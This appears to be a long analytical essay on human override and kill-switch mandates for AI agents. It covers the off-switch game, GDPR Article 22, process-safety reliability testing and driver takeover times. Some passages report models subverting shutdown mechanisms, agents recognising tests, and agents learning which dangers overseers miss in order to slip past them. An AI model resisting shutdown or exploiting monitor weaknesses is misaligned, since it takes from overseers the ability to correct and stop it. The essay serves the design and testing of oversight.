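The argument so far assumes that the system will not interfere with its switch. A machine tool has no reason to interfere, but an AI system that pursues a goal might, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is turned off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, a definition that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes from Nate Soares and colleagues.

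*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI system would have its own reason to accept human correction. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action would be good for them. The robot can take the action at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

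Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. For an agent, this might be a cleanup command that usually saves some time but occasionally deletes something valuable. Acting alone has an expected value of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

A perfect overseer allows every good action and stops every bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9. The robot does better by waiting even though it is 90% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that waiting for an overseer who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

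An imperfect overseer can also help. One who allows every good action but stops only a fifth of the bad ones makes waiting worth 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 from acting alone. But the overseer has to tell good actions from bad. Someone who refuses a fifth of all requests at random blocks a fifth of the good actions along with a fifth of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the robot does better by acting alone.

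Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out a robot's best choice for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human error.

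The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the overseer's skill. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking a human and loses whenever the human wrongly refuses. An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. Designers can't fix this just by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

The game supports overrides in principle, because a well-designed system does better with a competent overseer than alone. Approval fatigue lets bad actions through, and in the game it also removes the system's reason to wait, because an overseer who answers without looking gives the system no information.

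The result assumes that the robot already wants what is good for the human, and nobody has shown that today's agents reliably do. It also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If it had another source, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

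| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot see which kind of code the assistant has, so the human can do no better than refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which can crash the computer. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares a rational human's goals may sometimes do better by acting without permission. Giving the human more information can help, but Garber and colleagues also found cases in which it gives the AI reason to defer less often.

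Training is another possible way to make a system corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown may make deference stable. It adds that building an agent that stays indifferent to correction remains an unsolved problem. Regulators who mandate an override cannot assume that either approach has worked, so the mechanism has to work even on a system that resists being stopped.

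### When several steps fail together

Critics can object that the steps in the formula are not independent. An agent capable of causing a catastrophe may also be good at hiding its actions, acting before anyone can respond, and interfering with the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that earlier models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) warns that by the time people recognise how capable a system is, it may be too late to stop it from preventing its own shutdown.

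The formula itself survives the objection, since each figure already depends on the earlier steps having succeeded. The mistake is to measure the steps separately, average each over all kinds of emergency, and multiply the averages. Suppose half of emergencies are ordinary malfunctions, in which the person responds properly 90% of the time and the mechanism works 90% of the time. In the other half an agent is evading control, and both figures are 10%. Each average is 50%, and multiplying them predicts that the override will succeed 25% of the time. The true rate is 41%:

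(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.41

Because of the dependence, the override succeeds more often than the multiplication predicts, but nearly all of its successes are in stopping ordinary malfunctions. If an evasive agent does a hundred times as much damage as a malfunction, the override prevents less than 2% of the total damage. A company could report a good success rate and still have almost no protection against the disasters that prompted the mandate.

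The premise that overrides add a separate last layer of protection has a similar problem. A model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them may also behave well whenever its supervisor is watching. The supervisor would then be least likely to catch the failures that testers missed.

Supporters can answer by proposing a more independent override. Where safety requires it, the 2023 EU regulation requires self-propelled machinery to have a "fully independent" emergency control to slow and stop it if the main device fails. An equivalent for AI agents would work from outside the agent, such as by revoking its passwords or cutting power to its servers, without relying on the agent to obey a message. Independent detection matters too, as Hugging Face showed when it caught agents that OpenAI had lost track of.

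Conitzer discusses the stranger remedy of giving the AI the primary goal of being turned off. A system with that goal has no reason to resist its off switch, but it might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every site where someone can halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. Perez expects some stops to fail anyway, and wants the law to require backups that do not depend on AI.

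## The case that required overrides mainly secure approval

An override that prevents a quarter of the harm makes a system safer only if the system and its uses stay as they were. Sceptics of override mandates argue that once a person can step in, officials approve systems they would otherwise have rejected, companies use them for riskier work, and nobody asks whether the person can do the job.

### How much extra danger cancels an override

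Let h be the harm a system would cause in a year without an override, and p the share of it that the override averts. The remaining harm is h × (1 − p). Now let the hazard grow by a fraction g because the override makes people feel safer. The override has achieved nothing once the harm is back at h:

h × (1 + g) × (1 − p) = h, so g = p ÷ (1 − p)

If overrides prevent a quarter of accidents (p = 0.25), a one-third increase in work (g = 1/3) brings the number of accidents back to its original level. Agents that would have caused 12 accidents a year cause 9 once their supervisors have an override. If the company then gives them a third more work, they would cause 12 with the override and 16 without it.

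| Share of harm averted | Growth in hazard that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The safety gain from a weak override is therefore easy to cancel. Mark Beall, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, expects developers with a switch to move into higher-stakes markets, where a mistake could easily do a third more harm. A third more work would also bring more of the agents' benefits, but the bill's sponsors present it as a way to reduce danger, and that reduction would be gone.

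The share of harm averted can even be negative, if people reverse more good decisions than bad ones.

### What people do with the power to overrule

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that US policymakers increasingly treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard for government AI. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for this safeguard. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's recommendations. The other seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, which roughly means that the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it, and weighs other information.

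Green finds little evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often err in the other direction by overruling recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output doesn't necessarily help, because explanations can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

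Some of the evidence is more favorable. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and one evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors. Much of Green's evidence also comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. A supervisor who sees an agent emailing strangers has an easier judgment to make. So the research gives good reason to doubt an untested override, but it doesn't provide a value of p for AI agents.

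### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what that person is for, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) in *Humans in the Loop*. They list nine roles, which bear on harm in different ways:

| Role | What the person does | Bearing on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors and bias, or adapts a result to an unusual case | Reduces error if the person judges well |
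| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Reduces harm if the person acts in time |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Can leave time to notice a problem |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | Makes the decision easier to accept, even if the reasons are invented afterwards |
| Dignitary | Treats the people affected as people | Matters for other reasons |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Encourages care if the person has real control; otherwise absorbs blame |
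| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something | None in itself |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | None in itself |
| Interface | Links the system to its users | Indirect, if it helps people use the system correctly |

One person can fill several of these roles, but the roles have different requirements. An employee who reviews loan refusals to catch errors needs time, the applicant's file and permission to disagree, while a stand-in only needs to sign. If the law requires only "human review", the company can comply by having a stand-in sign, which is cheaper. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, but they give no count.

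### Approval without proof

An override can replace assurance in three ways. A rule can give a system credit toward safety requirements for having one, a human step can move the system into a less strictly regulated legal category, or the operator can take blame that would otherwise push the developer to make the system safer.

The 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Loomis* resembles safety credit. It concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in such programs, but let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It also required each score to come with a list of concerns about the program. As Green objects, the court relied on judges to correct the program without evidence that they do so well. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial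 judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only if it influences them. Critics also find safety credit in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX and in the car-safety standard ISO 26262.

In US medical software, a human step can change a product's legal class. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is generally not a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice, so its developer avoids the Food and Drug Administration's costly review before sale. Crootof and colleagues report that Duke University's team worked closely with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, would not need that review. This doesn't show that Sepsis Watch was unsafe, but the law depends on whether the developer intends a professional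 to review the advice and doesn't require evidence that professionals catch the software's mistakes.

Some newer US bills offer a similar bargain. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes bills that exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI, for instance in a healthcare document, once a person has reviewed the result. Because the bills accept any kind of review, Khan warns that a cursory one can become "an escape clause".

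### The credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a decision differently if a human takes part in it. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

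A bank that automatically refuses loans might therefore find it cheaper to have an employee confirm each refusal. Some scholars read "solely" so literally that even this nominal step would take the decision outside Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities, however, requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and treats a decision as automated if the reviewer has no actual influence on it.

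In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company produced an automated credit score and another made the final decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If that was right, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

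The CJEU rejected that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. The CJEU warned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

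Under the ruling, a company that stays outside the article can also avoid duties that come closer to assurance than a person's signature does. The CJEU said that if a country authorises automated decisions by law, the safeguards must include appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors.

The court's approach is harder to evade than a rule requiring only that a person be present, because it depends on how closely the result follows the score. But a high rate of agreement can mean either that the reviewer isn't thinking or that the system is usually right. Green makes a similar objection to guidance that treats too much agreement as a sign of automation. If a program gets 95 of 100 loan decisions right and a reviewer reverses ten at random, the reviewer will on average undo 9.5 correct decisions and fix 0.5 wrong ones. Errors rise from 5 to 14, even though the reviewer looks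 more independent.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Companies could then rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents those states, announced its agreed position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article remains in force.

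The Commission's version would let companies automate openly, so they would have less reason to hire nominal reviewers. But it would not by itself give them a reason to prove their systems are accurate.

### Taking the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over it.

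One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying. The crew let the plane stall, and it hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. French investigators also identified problems with training and with the feedback the pilots received, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

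Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has not failed by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

The US Navy made a similar judgment after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations by accident. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. After surveying its crews, though, the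 Navy decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish also studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. The cases show who gets blamed after an accident, but not that companies keep operators to take the blame.

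Developers still have less legal incentive to fix a system when its operators share the liability. Suppose a fix would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $8 million in expected damages. A developer who must pay all the damages will make the fix. If courts assign half of them to operators, the fix saves the developer only $4 million, which is less than it costs. US judges regularly hold a person liable for accidents involving robots, according to Crootof and colleagues, and a doctor who follows a program's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than its developer. Operators can also face criminal charges, as Uber's test driver did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat.

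### Legitimacy, improvement and repeal

Defenders of mandates can answer that legitimacy and accountability are valuable even if they don't reduce error. When a Michigan system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud, they deserved someone who would hear their side. Instead, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement.

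This is a good reason to require a person in decisions about benefits, loans or prison sentences, provided that the person can change the result, but a poor reason to require a stop button on a coding agent, since nobody is wronged if the agent lacks one. The appearance of legitimacy can also mislead people. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey-based study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and they note that a human may make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate. As for accountability, they think it is fair to hold people responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to decide. A programmer facing a long series of permission prompts has the power but may lack the other three.

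Another answer is that weak oversight can get better. Michigan offers some support, because an audit found that 93% of MIDAS's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. If review caused the whole difference, it cut the error rate by about 53%, and the state could have made slightly more than twice as many accusations without increasing the number of false ones. But the comparison wasn't an experiment, so reviewers may have received different kinds of cases. And because 44% of the reviewed findings were still wrong, the system needed other fixes besides human review.

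Legislators are trying to strengthen human review. Khan describes a California bill, SB 947, that would require an employer's reviewer to gather independent evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation to fire someone. Another, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, making it harder to shift the blame onto them. An early version of a third, SB 1011, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept an AI's recommendations. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose adding pauses at important moments, rotating supervisors before they tire, and having supervisors regularly practice the skills they need.

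These ideas address known causes of failure, and raising p from 25% to 50% would triple the growth in hazard needed to cancel the override's benefit. But so far they are mostly proposals. Explanations also seemed a sensible way to help overseers until studies found that they could increase misplaced trust. A regulator should wait for evidence that a new design works before granting any credit for it.

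Finally, defenders are right that removing the duty would not produce assurance. In the earlier example, taking away an override that averts a quarter of the harm would raise the company's accidents from 9 back to 12. Repeal would help only if regulators responded by demanding more proof or rejecting more systems, and repeal would not make them do either.

Green would keep human oversight, but wants a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval through public review. An algorithm that needs frequent human corrections should be improved or dropped. This process suits a court or welfare office better than a company whose customers set up new agents every day, since the public could hardly review each one.

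For those agents, lawmakers could still require an override but not accept it as a substitute for other safeguards, just as machinery law requires guards as well as an emergency stop. The equivalent change to Article 22 would apply the duties to explain decisions and minimise errors whether or not an employee signs the decision. That would burden many decisions in which software plays only a modest part, so lawmakers would need to set a threshold for how much the software influences a decision. Above that threshold, a bank would gain no legal advantage from a nominal reviewer, and would have a reason to hire a real one only if the reviewer improved its decisions.

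## The case for testing overrides instead of requiring their presence

A bank that wants to know whether its loan reviewers improve decisions has to check. People who hold the third view would require a similar check for every override. They regard an override as a safety function, a part of the system meant to prevent a particular harm, and every safety function fails at some rate. They think rules should require that rate to be reported and base the override's safety credit on it. An untested override would get no credit, and a system with good enough safeguards of other kinds might not need an override.

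Chemical plants and refineries have worked this way, at least on paper, for about 25 years. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, in which they estimate how often something will start to go wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in ten years, the operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the filling one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The number of overflows a year is then

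0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 years. The plant compares this with the frequency it is willing to tolerate, and adds protection if the result is too high.

Some of the method's inventors wanted to use it to resist rules much like override mandates. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some early standards would have required an automatic safety system of a minimum quality wherever an accident could be serious enough, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had.

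### Hidden failures and test intervals

The valve's one-in-a-hundred figure is its probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's university slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain that the average probability is also the share of time a safety function is out of action. A valve can be stuck open for months without anyone noticing, until a test or an emergency requires it to close.

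The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, gives an approximation:

probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden failures × test interval ÷ 2

Multiplying the failure rate by the test interval gives the chance that the device breaks between one test and the next. A break may happen at any point in the interval, so a device that breaks stays broken for half the interval on average.

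A device with 0.00001 hidden failures an hour fails about once in 11 years. If it is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, it is out of action for an average of 0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.044 of the time, or about 16 days a year. Monthly tests reduce that fraction to about 0.0037, or 32 hours a year, without any change to the device. If nobody tests it, as the text of the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, it has about a 35% chance of being broken after five years.

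The approximation assumes that the failure rate is constant and low, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs are quick. These assumptions fit a valve better than a software kill switch, which is more likely to break when somebody changes the system around it, for instance by giving agents a new way to launch programs. The switch therefore needs a test after every significant change as well as at fixed intervals.

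A test also has to cover the whole function. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses invented figures for a valve that develops 0.016 faults a year. With a full test every four years, the valve's probability of failing when needed is 0.032. Partly closing it every three months would reveal just over half of the faults and lower that probability to 0.015. Doing this every hour would only lower it to 0.014, because the other faults would still go unnoticed until the full test. Likewise, a company could test its shutdown command every day and learn nothing about whether the person on duty would notice a reason to use it.

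Bridges and colleagues give a real example of a neglected part. Several companies studied their relief valves, which let out pressure before a vessel bursts, and estimated that they had a 0.1% to 2% probability of failure. But 1% to 4% of the time, someone had left a second valve on the same pipe shut, which made the relief valve useless, even though the second valve was tagged as open. The committee writing the industry's guidance decided that plants should assume a 10% probability of failure for this arrangement until an independent audit showed that the error was rare or they installed something more reliable. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a well-tested approval step that users have switched off.

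### Tenfold credit for a person

HSE says engineers typically assume the tank operator's one-in-ten chance of failure for a person who has to take the right action in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of those arrangements, one in a hundred may be achievable, but no better. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, expect about one in 20 under the best conditions, which analysts would normally round up to one in ten.

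Industrial plants usually claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from having a person respond to an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets them claim more only if they treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns.

Human performance varies widely, which is one reason for caution. Bridges and Clark estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, and a badly managed workload by up to 10. By that estimate, someone who fails one time in 20 when rested might fail every time when exhausted. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, adds that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as reliable as the original estimate assumed.

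Even the tenfold credit applies only if the person is independent of whatever went wrong. If one member of a work group causes the problem, nobody in that group normally counts as protection against it. Bridges and Clark extend this to supervisors, because people who work together come to trust each other. Chambers says HSE would also refuse credit if the operator relied on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or had other demands on their time.

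Many approval steps for AI agents would not meet these conditions. The user who approves a command may have written the mistaken instruction that led to it, and may know what the command does only from the agent's description.

The operator also needs enough time to respond before the accident becomes unavoidable. Plants have to check this on site, because some hand-operated valves take several people more than an hour to close. Finally, the plant needs records that an auditor can inspect. If it relies on its own data, everyone who might have to respond does a timed drill about once a year. Bridges and Clark assume that a person will certainly fail if their training leaves out the response or they don't practise it often enough.

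A plant therefore should not claim the tenfold reduction for a human response until it has tested that response. In practice, many plants claim it anyway. Bridges and colleagues complain that users of LOPA pick failure rates from published lists without checking that their own equipment or staff achieve them. Most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A law on AI overrides could have the same problem if regulators accepted published failure rates instead of test results.

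### A gate tested without its approver

A perfect score can also come from testing only the override mechanism. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before a simulated robot carries it out. In one experiment, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space the robot shared with people, some with human approval and some without. The software blocked 100% of the unapproved requests. When the researchers removed the override, all of those requests went through.

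However, no human took part. The researchers drew each approval at random and state that they tested the gate, not anyone's judgement. An approver who says yes to half of all requests at random lets through half of the dangerous ones, even if the gate blocks every unapproved request.

The result is useful as a test of one component, since an approval step is useless if the agent can act without waiting for the answer. The same simulation also shows why measuring components helps. The software's automatic monitoring missed about 39% of the violations that arose while the robot was working. It missed about three-quarters of the cases where a person came too close, mostly because it ignored proximity signals outside spaces designated as shared.

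### Planting dangerous cases

A person has to be tested differently from a valve, because a broken valve stays broken until someone finds the fault, while a person may miss one danger and catch the next. Chambers therefore uses the chance of human error per demand as the counterpart of a valve's probability of failure on demand. To estimate that chance, a tester has to present dangers repeatedly and count how many the person stops.

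For an approval step, this means planting dangerous requests among the harmless ones, as researchers have begun to do with the commands that AI agents ask people to approve. The tester has to block any planted request that someone approves, so that the test does no damage. The overseers should have their normal workload and should not know when they are being tested, because anyone can concentrate for a short time. Planted requests must also be rare. If one request in five is dangerous during the test but only one in 1,000 is dangerous at work, the test measures how people perform when they have more reason than usual to stay alert.

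The tester must count wrongful refusals too. Otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

If overseers catch each danger with probability r, and the cases are independent, they catch n in a row with probability rⁿ. People who catch 90% of dangers would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A run of 29 therefore supports the claim "at least 90%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "at least 99%" takes a run of 299:

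| Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Successes needed in a row | Requests needed if one in 1,000 is a planted danger |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 1 | 1,000 |
| At least 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 299,000 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to a shutdown mechanism, so a single successful demonstration of the kind California's panel recommends would support only the claim that the mechanism works at least 5% of the time.

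Good overseers can fail by bad luck. Someone who catches 95% of dangers has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 in a 29-case test. A longer test can allow one miss, since catching 45 out of 46 also supports "at least 90%".

A programmer who answers 100 requests a day would take 290 days to answer 29,000. Twenty-nine programmers could do it in ten days, with one planted danger each, but the result would be a group average and could hide one person who approves everything. The planted dangers also need to vary, because 29 versions of the same deletion command are closer to one trial than to 29.

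Given these numbers, an ordinary company could earn the tenfold credit, but a hundredfold credit would be expensive. Regulators should therefore be suspicious of anyone who claims that human approval is 99.9% reliable.

### Fewer requests and better-prepared overseers

Asking people to approve fewer actions would make the test cheaper and might also make them better at reviewing each one. This is another reason to match checkpoints to risk and reversibility, as the Singapore Consensus recommends (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Singapore's framework for agents, which the Consensus cites, names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

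Suppose that of every 1,000 requests an agent makes, one is dangerous and 900 are routine and easy to undo. If the agent carries out those 900 without asking, one in 100 of the remaining requests is dangerous, and a realistic test needs 2,900 requests instead of 29,000. But a dangerous action that the software wrongly classes as routine will never reach a person, so the sorting has its own probability of failure on demand and needs its own test.

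Bengio and colleagues don't say how reliable an agent must prove to be before its users relax these checkpoints. Deleting 299 folders without a harmful mistake supports the claim that at most 1% of an agent's deletions are harmful. At a 1% rate, an agent that deletes 100 folders a day would still make one harmful deletion a day on average. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* would also require evidence that the system detects its failures and recovers from them safely before anyone expands an agent's permissions.

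Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on the overseer. They propose breaks, rotation and practice, and also that people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not anchor them. Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, and software could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers should not appoint overseers who benefit when the agent's work goes through, and should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

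Mitchell and colleagues also want to measure how well overseers do their job. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Planting errors for them to catch gives more direct evidence, and a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for performance reviews. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

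Developers can use planted cases to find out which of these ideas work. If a new interface raises the share of dangers that people catch from 75% to 90%, a comparison with about 100 planted cases in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large developer could afford this test, and a regulator could require it before granting credit for the new design.

### Gamed tests, rare disasters and adaptive agents

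A company could pass such a test without having good oversight. It might hold the trial on a quiet morning with its best staff, or reuse planted cases until everyone recognises them. An outside tester can prevent the cruder tricks by choosing the cases and dates and testing whoever is on the normal rota. Real emergencies provide another check, but only if companies report their near misses. Bridges and colleagues think process plants should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every accident, and estimate that they actually report about two.

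Rare catastrophes are harder to test for, because nobody can stage 299 realistic ones. Success against ordinary bad commands is also weak evidence of how an override would perform in a new kind of disaster. Supporters of testing can accept this and agree that a regulator may require a kill switch for such emergencies, without giving it any safety credit. Tests can still expose bad oversight, since a team that misses a third of plainly destructive commands is unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

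Unlike a valve, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues make it a research priority to develop evaluations that still work when this happens. The problem matters less for testing the approver, because the tester can insert a dangerous request without involving the agent. Mitchell and colleagues raise a greater difficulty, which is that an agent might learn what its overseers tend to miss and choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly.

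Overseers who catch 95% of dangers in nine categories and 10% in a tenth would average 86.5% on a test with equal numbers from each category. But an agent that keeps to the tenth category would get past them nine times out of ten. A regulator should therefore look at the worst category as well as the average, and have skilled attackers search for weak spots again whenever the agent changes. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire approvers out or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries, so the planted cases should include both kinds.

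A shutdown mechanism that works from outside the agent, which Bengio and colleagues recommend, is also easier to test. An agent that recognises a drill might obey a request to stop and ignore the same request later, but it cannot choose whether to comply when someone cuts off its network access.

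## Can a driver take over in time? Evidence from automated cars

Automated cars that need a driver to take over rely on people with no training beyond what a driving licence requires. The driver may have had nothing to do for an hour. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and start steering covers more than 150 metres in that time.

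SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by how much of the driving the car does. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, needs a driver who stays alert and ready to take over at all times. UN rules published on EUR-Lex treat "driver control assistance systems" as Level 2. With a Level 3 system, drivers can stop watching the road in specified conditions but must stay in the seat and take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves everywhere, do not exist.

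At Level 2 the driver has to notice the car's mistakes, often without an alarm. At Level 3 the car alerts the driver, so the driver doesn't have to monitor it, which people do badly. But this only works for problems that the car's software detects.

### How long a handover takes

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, timed 26 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself while the driver monitored it or read a newspaper. From time to time, with no danger present, it prompted the driver to take over. At a simulated 70 mph, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The car would have travelled 800 metres during the slowest response. The median was about four and a half seconds after monitoring and about six after reading.

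Eriksson and Stanton found that their drivers, who had no reason to hurry, took substantially longer than drivers in earlier experiments, most of which had staged emergencies. The slowest driver, who took 25.7 seconds, may therefore have been able to act sooner. But in other simulator studies, drivers who got less warning reacted faster and then drove worse, and people who had been letting the car drive coped less well than people who had been driving all along. Someone can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that there is a lorry in the next lane. Researchers also lack a standard way to measure how well a takeover went, which makes their results hard to compare.

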